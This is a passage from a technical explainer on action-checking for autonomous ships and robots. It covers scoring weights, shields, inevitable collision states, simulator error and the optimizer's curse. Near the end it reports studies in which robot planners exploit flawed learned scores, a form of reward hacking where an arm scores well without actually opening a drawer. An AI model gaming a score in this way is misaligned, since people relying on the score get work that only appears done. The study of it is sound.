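They also replace the time factor with an exponential discount, which cuts a possible collision's weight by about 63 per cent for every 6 seconds until it would happen. In their simulations, small vessels met within a minute or two. A collision 300 seconds away, as in the crossing, would count for practically nothing, so using the same constant on a larger ship could remove most of its early warning.

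### Weights or hard limits

With a collision weight of 25, the penalty works almost like a hard limit in this encounter, because coming within 450 metres always scores worse than slowing down. Hagen used a collision weight of 0.5. With that weight and the obstacle at 4 metres per second, the 30-degree turn scores 0.76 and keeping course scores 0.85. Own ship would turn, but a pass at 234 metres would score hardly worse than a modest change of course. The 45-degree turn would score best only with a weight above about 2.4, and slowing down would score better than the 30-degree turn only with a weight above about 10.

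This happens because Hagen's weights were for a safe distance of 40 metres and encounters a fifth of the size, not because the weights were faulty. At the same speed, an encounter five times as large takes five times as long, so the time factor alone divides the collision term by five, while the penalty for a turn stays the same. A designer who copies weights from one vessel to another needs to check their effect at the new scale.

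A hard limit avoids that problem because the check discards any candidate that comes within 450 metres. Such limits can be fast to compute. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) describes a controller that treats avoidance as constraints in a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. In a simulated encounter with several vessels and shallow water, the controller found a solution in 0.65 milliseconds on average and 5.79 at most. It ran ten times a second, so these times were well within the 100 milliseconds available for each run. However, the evaluation covered only two encounters.

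Hard limits cause difficulty when no action satisfies all of them. Tengesdal and colleagues considered a hard limit on collision risk but kept the penalties instead. Their probabilities rest on simplified assumptions, so they would have had to choose the limit arbitrarily. They would also have had to add slack variables, which turn a hard limit back into a penalty by letting the optimiser exceed the limit and adding a penalty to the action's score when it does. They acknowledge that when every option is dangerous, even the action with the lowest score may lead to a collision, so this case needs separate handling.

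Limits also get harder to satisfy as the designer adds perturbed scenarios. In *Autonomous COLREGs-Compliant Decision Making using Maritime Radar Tracking and Model Predictive Control*, Kufoalor, Wilthil and colleagues avoid this by letting the extra scenarios affect only the score, so own ship always has an action to take, however many scenarios they add.

Eriksen and Breivik use a graded penalty with three nested regions around each moving obstacle. The boat may enter the outer margin region, but entering the safety region inside it is undesirable, and the boat should not enter the collision region at the centre. The algorithm requires more clearance when the boat departs from the manoeuvring rules, so the boat can still turn the wrong way under those rules if the other vessel leaves it no better option, but it has to pass further away. Unlike the 2016 formula, the graded penalty favours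 passing at 600 metres over passing at 451.

### Tuning

Johansen and colleagues used the same settings in all their simulations. They say that choosing the parameters is critically important but time-consuming, because the parameters are not completely independent. They leave systematic tuning methods to future research. Later work shows how much hand-tuned weights can differ. The table compares Hagen's two sets of weights with those of Tengesdal and colleagues, who started partly from Hagen's and continued by trial and error. All three sets were used with a safe distance of 40 metres.

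| Weight | Hagen, ship model | Hagen, instant response | Tengesdal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking Rule 14 or 15 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Leaving nominal speed | 2.5 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Changing the speed command | 2.0 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Course offset to port | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Course offset to starboard | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Changing the course command to port | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Changing the course command to starboard | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

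Hagen had to raise the speed weights for the simpler predictor. That predictor assumes the boat slows instantly, which overstates the benefit of slowing, so the check chose to slow the boat too often. The higher weights compensate for this error, and anyone who later improves the simulator should lower them again.

With the third set of weights, slowing down in the crossing would have a penalty of 8.5 instead of 3.75. If the obstacle moved at 4 metres per second, slowing down and the 30-degree turn would have nearly equal penalties, although the turn brings the vessels within the safe distance. The higher speed weights make own ship hold its speed in ordinary traffic, but they also increase the penalty on the most useful alternative when turning isn't enough.

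A designer can't see such effects in the total alone, but can test a set of weights by converting it into exchange rates. With the instant-response weights, the formula penalises slowing to half speed as heavily as a 75-degree turn to starboard. An experienced officer can judge whether that is reasonable without understanding the formula. The officer could also say how close a pass would justify each manoeuvre, which the designer could use to set the collision weight.

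Setting the parameters takes some non-technical judgement. If K depends on the type of vessel, the designer is deciding whether own ship should hit a ferry or a barge when it can't avoid both. Johansen and colleagues include economic, ethical and legal considerations among the factors that should influence the parameters.

Fixed weights may also suit one situation and not another. *Collaborative Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Ships Using Informed Scenario-Based Model Predictive Control* (2022) introduces parameters that adapt to the encounter. It also adds Rule 18, which covers responsibilities between different kinds of vessels, such as a motor ship and a vessel that is fishing. The added conditions can make the weights more appropriate, but each one adds a boundary where the ship's behaviour may change abruptly.

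### Penalties for changing the command

The 2016 risk factor jumps at the edge of the safe distance. In the crossing, the 30-degree turn passes the obstacle at exactly the safe distance of 450 metres if the obstacle is moving at 4.23 metres per second. The turn scores 0.6 if the obstacle is slightly faster and 6.8 if it is slightly slower. If the radar's speed estimate varies between 4.2 and 4.3 metres per second, a check without switching penalties will alternate between turning and slowing down.

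Johansen and colleagues saw some of this chattering in a simulated head-on encounter as the obstacle neared the edge of the safe distance. They say more cautious tuning and a smooth risk factor could have prevented it. The obstacle's path just touched the edge, which they took as a sign that the manoeuvre was no larger than necessary. Passing this close to the edge also means own ship tends to settle on tracks where a small error matters most.

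Switching penalties reduce the chattering. Hagen, and Tengesdal and colleagues, both penalise the square of the change in course offset and the size of the change in speed command, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose own ship has begun the 30-degree turn when the estimate drops to 4.2 metres per second. Continuing the turn now scores about 6.5 and slowing down about 4, so own ship slows down. When the estimate returns to 4.3, staying slow scores 2.0 and going back to the turn scores 2.35, which includes penalties for changing both commands, so own ship stays slow. It has changed its manoeuvre once instead of every few seconds, so the other crew can see what it is doing.

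The same penalties can delay a change own ship needs to make. Suppose it has just slowed to 2.5 metres per second and the obstacle then slows to 3.5. The vessels will now pass 349 metres apart, about 100 metres too close. If the list contains stopping but not the 45-degree turn, stopping is the best way to stay clear. Continuing slowly scores 4.6. Stopping would score 4.0, but the switching penalty raises that to 5.75, so own ship continues. The collision term grows as the closest approach gets nearer in time, and after about 145 seconds stopping has the lower score. Here own ship can still stop safely, because the obstacle will pass more than a kilometre ahead. With less room, that delay could use up the distance needed to stop.

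Later versions of the method also penalise ending a manoeuvre too soon. *MPC-based Collision Avoidance Strategy for Existing Marine Vessel Guidance Systems* (2018) relies on such penalties to make a vessel follow the collision rules without an accurate model of its guidance system. A designer can therefore install the check on different vessels without knowing exactly how each one steers back to its path.

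Kufoalor and colleagues tested a check with these costs on an 8-metre boat in the Trondheimsfjord in Norway, using a safe distance of 185 metres plus half the obstacle's length. In one trial, the radar tracker produced two competing tracks for the same tugboat. The shorter track was a significant hazard on the boat's path until the tracker dropped it. In the remaining track, the tug appeared to be about to cross. The boat reacted only slightly. The program kept the lost track in the score and gradually reduced its weight, so the hazard didn't vanish between passes. Kufoalor and colleagues credit the check's overall robustness for the steady course. They didn't repeat the encounter without the transitional costs or the gradual reduction, so the trial can't show how much either contributed.

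A designer can limit the delay by waiving the switching penalty when the current manoeuvre is clearly unsafe. In the crossing, the waiver could apply whenever own ship is predicted to pass within 400 metres of the obstacle. With a predicted distance of 349 metres, own ship would then stop at once, but the penalty would still keep it from switching back and forth when the estimate fluctuates around 450 metres.

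## When no candidate is safe

Suppose an autopilot is steering a ship along a narrow channel at 5 metres per second when another ship comes round a bend 600 metres ahead, heading straight towards the first at the same speed. Turning to either side would run the autopilot's ship aground. Every rollout ends in a collision or a grounding, but the autopilot must still issue a command.

### The least bad collision

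The 2016 ship method still returns a command when no candidate is safe, because it treats safety limits as penalties. Its hazard formula divides the square of the relative speed by the time remaining before the collision. If own ship keeps its speed, the ships collide after 60 seconds at a relative speed of 10 metres per second. If it could stop at once, they would collide after 120 seconds at 5 metres per second. Halving the speed and doubling the time cuts the collision term to an eighth. A real ship takes longer to stop, so the reduction would be smaller, but a slower impact does less damage, and the delay gives the other crew more time to act.

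A selector suits a ship because refusing every command would mean accepting whatever happens next. However, the autopilot receives the same kind of command whether the chosen rollout ends in a comfortable pass or a collision, so the check should also raise an alarm when even the best score exceeds a limit. The ranking is probably also less reliable when every candidate is unsafe. In the channel, the choice between hitting the other ship and running aground depends on the penalty the designer set for grounding.

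Refusal is better when the agent can stop in a state that stays safe until someone fixes the problem. An industrial robot arm inside a fence usually can, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't, because traffic keeps coming from behind.

A selector with a stop on its candidate list stops the arm only if stopping has the lowest score. A penalty for lost time may prevent that even when every other candidate exceeds the limit, whereas a gate would always stop the arm in that case.

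### Inevitable collision states

When every candidate fails, the mistake may have been made several steps earlier. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines these as states from which a collision eventually occurs, whatever trajectory the robot follows. The definition accounts for how both the robot and the obstacles move.

A harmless action can lead into such a state. Suppose the robot from the dynamic window example, which needs 64 centimetres to stop from 80 centimetres per second, is driving at that speed down a corridor too narrow to turn in. It is 80 centimetres from the end wall. If it keeps its speed for one more quarter-second step, it moves 20 centimetres and touches nothing. But it is then 60 centimetres from the wall, and even with full braking it will hit the wall at 20 centimetres per second. A check that looked only one step ahead would approve this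 step and the two after it.

According to *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook on planning, the region grows with the square of the speed. At 160 centimetres per second, the same robot would need 256 centimetres to stop. The textbook distinguishes an inevitable collision from being trapped. A car that can't back out of a dead-end alley is trapped, but it can still avoid a collision by stopping.

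A finite list of rollouts can't test the definition exactly, because the definition covers every possible trajectory over unlimited time. Even if all 52 ship manoeuvres fail, a 53rd might succeed, as the 45-degree turn did in the crossing. A manoeuvre that avoids collision until the end of the prediction horizon may still lead to one a minute later. But a program can show that a way out exists by finding one that ends somewhere the agent can safely stay.

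### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, builds a gate on this idea. A learned policy does the task, and a backup policy, such as braking, brings the robot to safety. At every step, the program does the following:

1. It simulates the proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
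3. If the backup reaches a state where the robot can stay safely, without passing through an unsafe state, the robot carries out the proposed action.
4. If the backup reaches an unsafe state or runs out of steps, the robot carries out the backup policy's action from its present state instead.

Suppose the corridor robot starts 100 centimetres from the wall. One step forward leaves 80 centimetres, which is enough for braking, so the program allows it. A second step would leave 60 centimetres, and the simulated braking run from there hits the wall. The robot therefore brakes while it still has 80 centimetres and can stop 16 centimetres short of the wall. It doesn't have to stop completely, because the program returns control to the learned policy as soon as a proposed action passes the test.

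Bastani calls a state *recoverable* if the backup policy can bring the robot safely from there to a safe resting state within N steps. The safety guarantee follows by induction:

- The robot starts in a safe resting state, which is recoverable.
- Suppose the present state is recoverable. If the proposed action leads to another recoverable state, the robot takes it and remains recoverable.
- If the proposed action doesn't, the robot takes one step of the backup policy. Since the present state is recoverable, the backup has a safe route to rest. One step along this route leaves the remainder of it available, so the new state is recoverable too.
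- Every state the robot visits is therefore recoverable, and a recoverable state is safe by definition.

The learned policy can be any neural network, because the proof assumes nothing about it. The part of the backup that brings the robot to rest can also be a learned policy, because the program simulates it before relying on it. If this part is poor, the robot makes less progress but stays safe. Only the last part, which keeps the robot at rest, must be proven safe. The program can treat a timeout as a failed test, so a slow computer makes the robot more cautious rather than less safe.

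The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- The simulator predicts the robot's motion exactly, and the motion has no random part.
- The robot's perception is accurate, so the program has the true positions of the obstacles.
- The robot starts in a safe resting state.
- The backup leads to a place that stays safe indefinitely.

The last assumption is hard to satisfy at sea, where stopping isn't enough. A ship's backup would have to lead to a place such as an anchorage away from traffic, and the program would have to predict how other vessels would move along the way.

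Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that has to move to the right while balancing a pole, which may tilt by at most 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees. The learned policy had trained on runs of 200 steps and was safe at that length without the shield, so adding the shield only reduced the distance the cart covered. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy spent almost all its time in unsafe states, while the shielded policy always stayed within the limit. The policy hadn't trained on runs this long, but the physics was the same, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the simulator is wrong.

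### Random disturbances

Wind or uneven friction can make each run of the backup policy turn out differently. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) therefore simulate the backup many times, drawing random disturbances from a known distribution. They fit a box around the sampled states at each time step, and together the boxes form a tube. The robot may carry out the proposed action only if the whole tube is safe and ends in a region where a stabilising controller can hold the robot.

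With enough samples, each box is likely to contain nearly all possible outcomes. Let n be the number of variables that describe the state, e the share of outcomes that may fall outside the box, and b the accepted probability that the box is too small. Li and Bastani require

N ≥ [n ln(2eₙN/n) + ln(4/b)] / e²

where eₙ is the constant 2.718. For a state with four variables, e = 1 per cent and b = 0.1 per cent, this comes to about 630,000 simulated runs. The researchers used 1,500 in their tests. By the same formula, 1,500 runs only guarantee that each box contains about 84 per cent of outcomes, and the permitted errors add up over the time steps.

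Li and Bastani argue that their backup controller is much safer in practice than these bounds suggest. They tested it on the cart and on two types of simulated vehicle that had to avoid obstacles, with 50 scenarios and three random seeds per test. The unshielded policy was frequently unsafe, and the original shield, which ignores disturbances, was only slightly better. The new shield had no safety failures. In the hardest test, the probability of reaching the goal fell by about 20 per cent. If each test had 150 runs, seeing no failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 2 per cent.

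Even with enough samples, the guarantee doesn't last indefinitely, because each step carries a small chance of a disturbance too large for the backup. To save time, Li and Bastani also calculated the boxes in advance from a single starting state, which they acknowledge breaks the theoretical guarantee.

### Recovery that makes progress

A backup policy that only brakes can leave a robot stuck in front of an obstacle. At each step, the learned policy selects a forward action and the shield blocks it.

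*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) adds a planner that runs when the shield rejects a proposed action. The planner looks five steps ahead for the action sequence that makes the most progress, considering only sequences whose states are all recoverable with the plain backup. The robot takes the first action of the best sequence, or uses the plain backup if the planner finds none. The induction still works because the robot never leaves the recoverable states.

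In eight simulated tests with moving obstacles, the shield intervened about 21 times per episode on average, 76 per cent less than the standard method, which intervened 90 times. Part of the reduction comes from training, since the policy learns from the planner's actions. Banerjee and colleagues also report 29 per cent higher returns, a measure of how well the agent did its task.

The planner's benefit varied widely between tests. In one test, the goal lay behind two rotating walls, each with a small opening. The standard shield intervened 240 times per episode and kept pushing the agent back from the first opening, so most trained agents never got through. With the planner, interventions fell to 24 per episode, and the return rose from −0.9 to 13.0. In another test, interventions fell only from 145 to 105. Planning took 0.4 seconds per step, and the method still needs a perfect model without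 random disturbances.

### Using a way back as the safety test

The shields covered so far need a description of the unsafe states. This can be hard to write for a robot on rough ground, where many combinations of speed, slope and rock could tip it over. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) removes this requirement by assuming that the robot can never leave an unsafe state. For example, a robot that has overturned or broken a wheel can't drive back to where it was.

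One program simulates the proposed action, then searches for a sequence of commands that returns the robot to its previous state. If it finds one, the new state is safe. If the robot starts somewhere safe and every step passes this test, the whole trajectory is safe. When the search fails, the program samples another action from the policy, and after a set number of failures it abandons the attempt. During training, it then resets the environment. Outside training, the robot could retrace its path using the return sequences already found.

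The search counts as successful if the robot comes within a chosen tolerance of its previous state. Pflueger and Everett tested two tolerances in a simulated area with 15 obstacles, using 300,000 random trajectories of 10 steps. No unsafe state passed under either tolerance. The tighter tolerance produced 264,064 false alarms, or about 9 per cent of the 3 million possible checks, and the looser one produced 27,974, or about 1 per cent. Loosening the tolerance further would eventually let unsafe states through.

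The simulator still has to represent the damage. If two simulated hulls can pass through each other, the program will find a way back from a collision. The test also rejects harmless actions that can't be undone, such as pouring a glass of water. It permits harmful actions, such as knocking over someone else's glass, if the robot can still return. At sea, own ship could return to its earlier position, but the other ships would have moved.

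### Looking for futures that finish the task

An action can pass the immediate safety check but leave the policy no chance of completing the task safely. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *safe dead end* and studies it in vision-language-action policies, which are learned robot policies that follow written instructions. Unlike an inevitable collision state, a safe dead end depends on the policy, because another controller might still complete the task safely.

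Their ideal score for an action a is

S(a) = log π(a) + βR(a) − λC(a) + log Z(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the policy assigns to the action, R and C are the action's immediate reward and safety cost, and β and λ are weights. Z(a) is the average of a value over everything that could follow the action, where the value is zero unless the robot completes the task safely. If both weights are zero, Z(a) is the probability of safe completion. For a dead end, Z(a) is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the policy's preference for the action can't offset it.

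The main method estimates these futures from recent history instead of simulating them, for example by penalising a move the robot has just tried without success. When no alternative passes its filters, it keeps the policy's original action. Across six combinations of task and policy, it lowered the average safety cost by 1.9 to 57.5 per cent, and task success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy. However, when Nguyen and colleagues tested the estimate's contribution separately, the confidence intervals for its effect on cost and violations all included zero.

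Another version used rollouts on 172 simulated tasks in which a robot had to fetch an object. It could look ahead only once, in the first 16 steps. It compared the current action with up to two alternatives, simulated four continuations of each, and picked the action with the highest share of continuations that finished the task at zero safety cost.

| Method | Tasks completed | Completed at zero safety cost | Average safety cost |
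|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 57.0% | 28.5% | 4.05 |
| Main method | 58.7% | 27.9% | 3.23 |
| Main method with one lookahead | 58.7% | 30.2% | 3.12 |

The lookahead raised the number of safe completions from 48 to 52. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.344, which corresponds to seven tasks gained and three lost). Four continuations also give only a very rough estimate of an action's chance of safe completion. An action with a 30 per cent chance would fail in all four 24 per cent of the time and look like a dead end. The experiment shows that this kind of lookahead can run inside a robot's control program, but not that it makes the robot safer.

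### A robot that never stalls

*Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani and colleagues, 2026) avoids simulation to save time. A small language model receives the robot policy's internal state and a proposed sequence of movements. It writes a short description of the predicted outcome and labels the sequence positive or negative. It learned to do this from a larger model that had access to the outcomes in the simulator.

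The policy proposes five sequences, and the robot carries out one with a positive label. If all five are negative, it carries out one of them anyway so that the control loop never stalls. The check therefore has no effect when every candidate looks bad. This can be reasonable if a negative label only means that the robot will stand still or make no progress, since a doubtful movement may be better than doing nothing. But if the label means that the arm is about to hit someone, the robot needs a backup action instead.

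The larger of two versions raised the success rate in seven of eight test sets. In a football task, the rate rose from 65 to 80 per cent, though that is only three more successes in 20 episodes. Pappa and colleagues report an average gain of 9.3 percentage points, which matches the average for the better version in each of the seven sets where the check helped. The larger version's average gain over all eight sets is 7 points. Their reported label accuracy of 91.4 per cent also covers only three test sets, and the average over all eight is 88.5 per cent.

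In an analysis of 900 episodes from the eighth set, which has 90 different tasks, moderate rejection improved success by 1.7 per cent, and by 17.5 per cent on tasks where the policy was weak, but heavier rejection reduced success by 4.4 per cent. The smaller version adds 0.26 seconds per decision, compared with 3.7 seconds reported for an earlier method that predicts visual outcomes. There would therefore be time to check a prepared backup as well.

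### The automatic pull-up

Since 2014, the United States Air Force has used a gate with a strong backup on F-16 fighters, called the automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It continuously predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about 5 g, and compares this path with a stored map of terrain heights. The pilot flies freely as long as the recovery would clear the ground by a set margin. When the predicted clearance is about to fall below that margin, the system performs the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

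Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second. A 5 g pull-up follows an arc with a radius of about a kilometre and loses about 135 metres of height. If the aircraft first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 100 metres. The system can therefore wait until the aircraft is about 235 metres above flat ground, plus the safety margin.

The system deliberately intervenes late because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and an early pull-up could ruin a mission or endanger the aircraft. The designers ranked doing no harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions, and the pilot can override the recovery.

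The Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots. In 2016, for example, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. These rescues show that the backup works in real emergencies, but not how often it intervenes unnecessarily or misses a danger.

Avoiding terrain also suits the method unusually well because terrain doesn't move, engineers can measure an aircraft's response in flight tests, and the sky above is nearly always a safe place to go. A ship in a crowded channel has no direction that is nearly always safe.

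### Deciding what to do

A person can help only while there is still time to avoid the danger. In the head-on encounter, own ship must start a 30-degree turn within about six and a half minutes to stay 1.5 nautical miles from the other ship. After about seventeen and a half minutes, even a 90-degree turn is too late. A check that refers the decision to an officer should set the deadline early enough for the backup action to still work, and carry out that action if the officer hasn't answered by then.

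A designer can work down the following table and use the first row that applies.

| Situation | Response | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can rest safely, and waiting does little harm | Stop, then ask a person how to continue | A robot arm in a fenced cell, or a software agent that hasn't yet sent a message | The resting state may not stay safe |
| The agent can't rest, but the backup will work for longer than a person needs to answer | Ask a person, with the backup as the default at the deadline | A ship with another vessel 8 nautical miles ahead | The person may have too little information or answer too late |
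| The backup works only if it starts now | Use the backup | An aircraft diving towards the ground | The simulator may be wrong about the backup |
| No backup leads to safety | Carry out the least hazardous candidate and sound an alarm | A ship in a narrow channel with another vessel close ahead | The score may rank the remaining dangers badly |

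## How simulator error changes the choice

Every simulator has some error, but an error changes the choice only if it moves a candidate across a safety limit or past another candidate in the ranking. Whether that happens depends on the error's size and how much it affects each candidate. An error can affect all candidates equally, affect some more than others, or grow as the simulator predicts further ahead. The simulator can also omit a hazard entirely.

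### Errors that affect every candidate alike

In the crossing encounter, own ship and an obstacle would collide after 300 seconds, and own ship has to stay at least 450 metres away. Suppose the program measures the distance between the two ships' radar antennas rather than between their hulls. It then overestimates the distance at every closest approach by, say, 120 metres.

The error doesn't change the order of the candidates. The 30-degree turn passes at 429 metres instead of 549, slowing down passes at 551 instead of 671, and the 45-degree turn passes at 692 instead of 812. A selector that picks the largest distance would still choose the 45-degree turn, but a gate with a 450-metre limit would wrongly accept the 30-degree turn.

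The 2016 hazard formula leads to the same mistake as the gate, even though it is part of a selector. It assigns no risk beyond 450 metres and then ranks the smallest detour first, so own ship makes the 30-degree turn. A wider margin fully corrects this kind of error. If the designer adds 120 metres to the limit, the check rejects the 30-degree turn and keeps the other two.

### Errors that affect some candidates more than others

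Suppose now that the distances are right, but own ship's steering gear takes 60 seconds to respond, while the simulator turns the ship at once. Two ships on a collision course approach each other at a steady rate, and the direction from one to the other stays the same. After 60 of the 300 seconds, they are therefore four-fifths as far apart as at the start, in the same direction. If own ship starts to turn then, its closest approach is four-fifths of the predicted distance. The delay doesn't affect slowing down, which doesn't need the rudder.

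| Candidate | Predicted closest approach | Actual closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 30° to starboard | 549 m | 439 m |
| Turn 45° to starboard | 812 m | 649 m |
| Slow to 2.5 m/s | 671 m | 671 m |

The check chooses the 30-degree turn, which breaks the limit. The simulator's prediction gives this turn a hazard score of 0.6 instead of about 8.9. The delay also reverses the order of the other two distances, so slowing down keeps own ship slightly further away than the 45-degree turn does.

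Repeating the check reduces the effect of the simulator's error. Every five seconds, the program simulates the 30-degree turn again from a ship that still hasn't turned, and the predicted closest approach shrinks. After 55 seconds it drops to 448 metres, and the program orders the 45-degree turn. If that order also takes a minute to work, own ship turns 30 degrees after 60 seconds and another 15 degrees after 115, and passes at about 590 metres. But repeating the check only helps enough if there is time for the new order to work. In an encounter a third of the size, with a limit of 150 metres, the same delay would leave own ship only about 86 metres from the obstacle.

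The same type of error occurred in the 2016 wind demonstration, where stopping looked safe until the rollouts included the wind. Leaving out the wind caused a small error for most course changes, because the autopilot can correct for wind, but a large error for stopping. Johansen and colleagues didn't report what would have happened if the ship had stopped, so the demonstration shows that the error changed the choice, but not whether it would have caused a collision.

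If every simulator score is wrong by at most δ, the chosen candidate's true score is at most 2δ worse than the best candidate's, because the best candidate can look worse by δ and the chosen one better by δ. *World Action Planner* (2026), a paper on robots that plan using a learned world model, derives a bound of this form, with an extra term for mistakes in comparing the predictions.

Simulator error can't reverse the order of two candidates if the gap between their scores is larger than the sum of their largest possible errors. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) proves the equivalent result for choosing steps in language-model reasoning. In the crossing, the 45-degree turn scores 1.4 and slowing down scores 3.75, so errors of up to 1.1 in each score can't reverse their order. The steering delay changes the 30-degree turn's score by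 about 8.3, far more than the gaps between the candidates' scores.

*Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) applies the same reasoning to learned world models. It compares each candidate's predicted cost before and after a change in the input. This takes a second rollout for every candidate, so the study uses the comparison to analyse planners after their runs rather than during planning.

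### Errors that grow along the horizon

Each step of a rollout starts from the previous predicted state, so the simulator carries its errors forward. Let e be the largest error it makes in a single step when it starts from the correct state. Let L be the factor by which a step can enlarge a difference that already exists. The error after one step is at most e, after two steps eL + e, and after T steps

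e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is exactly 1, the sum is simply eT. The table shows the bound for an error of 0.1 metres per step.

| L | After 30 steps | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.6 m | 1.9 m | 2.0 m |
| 1 | 3 m | 6 m | 12 m |
| 1.05 | 6.6 m | 35 m | 696 m |

L can be below 1 for a ship's sideways position, because the autopilot steers back to the path and removes old errors. L is 1 for an error in speed, which adds the same distance at every step. L exceeds 1 when a small difference grows, for example when it determines whether a gripper just misses a cup or knocks it over. A designer can estimate L by starting two rollouts from slightly different states and measuring how quickly they separate. To estimate e, the designer has to compare single predicted steps with recorded ones.

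The bound assumes that all the errors push in the same direction. With L = 1 and an error of 0.1 metres per step, it gives 6 metres after 60 steps, whereas random, independent errors would typically add up to about 0.8 metres. Errors from a wrong mass or a missing current usually push in the same direction, so the bound is more realistic for them.

Errors that grow over time can also change the ranking of actions. In the crossing, the closest approach comes after 212 seconds for the 45-degree turn and after 360 seconds for slowing down, so errors in the prediction for slowing down have much longer to grow. The time factor in the 2016 formula gives later dangers less weight. This reduces false alarms, but it also favours actions whose danger comes late, when the prediction is least reliable.

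### Hazards the simulator doesn't contain

If radar misses a kayak, simulating more scenarios or widening the margin around the listed vessels won't protect it. An evasive turn may even be riskier than the nominal action, because the mission planner has checked the nominal path against the charts, but nobody has checked the water the ship would turn into.

A separate safety check protects against simulator error only if it uses data that the simulator doesn't, such as from a lookout, a camera or a second sensor that works differently from the first.

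### Why the winning score is usually too good

The lowest score tends to understate a candidate's hazard, even if the simulator is right on average. Suppose 50 candidates are equally hazardous and each score has an independent random error that follows a bell curve. The check picks the candidate whose error lowers its score the most, so the chosen score is on average about 2.25 standard deviations below the true value. The gap is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 candidates and 3.2 for 1,000.

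*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where people rank options by their estimated value. Its simulation contained an error, and a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gave new figures for a choice among three options. If all three are equally good, the true value of the option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22), and the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the shortfall is 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98 per cent of the time.

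When the candidates are equally good, simulator error doesn't make a selector's choice any worse. A gate may still accept an unsafe action, because it compares the score with a fixed limit and the error can make that score too favorable.

A selector can also choose badly if the simulator predicts some candidates less accurately than others. Suppose ten candidates have a true hazard of 0 and prediction errors with a standard deviation of 1, while ten others have a true hazard of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 3. The lowest predicted hazard averages −1.5 in the first group and −3.6 in the second, so the check will usually pick one of the more hazardous candidates. On a ship, the poorly predicted candidates could be reverse manoeuvres if the designer tested the model mainly on forward motion.

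The standard correction moves each score towards the value the designer expected before the simulation, and moves unreliable scores further. If m is the expected hazard, s is the spread of true hazards around it, and n is the standard deviation of a score's error, the score V becomes

m + (V − m) × s²/(s² + n²)

With m = 0.5 and s = 1, the two lowest scores in the example become −0.5 and 0.1, so the check selects an action from the safer group. According to the lecture slides *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025), Smith and Winkler showed that this kind of correction removes the bias, but someone has to supply the probability distributions.

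The bias for the 52 ship manoeuvres is probably smaller than 2.25 standard deviations, because a 30-degree and a 45-degree turn share most of their errors. Running all the candidates through the same random scenarios also helps, because some of the luck in the sample then affects every candidate alike. Adding a candidate can still make the choice worse, which could not happen with a perfect simulator. A flawed simulator may overrate the new candidate enough that the check picks it over a better one.

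### Searching harder against a flawed score

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured this harm in simulated robots. The simulator predicted the motion exactly, so all the errors came from the score. A neural network had learned to assign that score from comparisons of pairs of clips, made by people or by a program. At each step, the planner sampled 256 action sequences near the plan of a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, then carried out the first action of their weighted average. "Hard" search put nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring sequence, while "gentle" search spread the weight more evenly across the sequences.

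The clearest failure came when the arm had to open a drawer. The copied policy opened it in all 10 runs without any search. With a score learned from 300 pairs that a person had compared, gentle search opened it in all 20 runs and hard search in none, because the arm pulled in front of the handle without touching it. Hard search with the exact score improved the result, so the search method didn't cause the failure. More search isn't always harmful, since it improved the results on a window-opening task even with learned scores.

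The learned score had looked accurate beforehand, agreeing with the person on 97 per cent of comparisons kept out of training. Another drawer score was right on 88 per cent of such comparisons, but its correlation with the true result was only 0.07 among the sequences the planner considered. Many of these sequences are very similar, and the score has to rank them correctly. A designer should therefore test a simulator on the candidates the check has to compare, not on ordinary recorded motion.

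Bakshi and Bose also calculated the worst case. If the scoring errors across N candidates have a standard deviation of σ, the top-scoring candidate's actual advantage can fall short of its predicted advantage by up to σ√(N − 1), or about 16σ for 256 candidates. An error shared by every candidate doesn't count, because it doesn't change the weights. This worst case is very pessimistic because it assumes nearly all the error falls on the chosen candidate, but it shows why adding candidates can weaken the guarantee.

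### The robot study with flawed simulators

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of simulator errors. They used a learned robot policy on 20 simulated household tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 60 cases. The robot had to handle objects without grasping them wrongly, hitting obstacles or touching simulated human hands.

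At each decision, the check worked as follows:

1. The policy proposed 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75 short sequences of movements.
2. A physics simulator ran each sequence for five control steps.
3. A score combined predicted safety violations and progress on the task, with equal weight.
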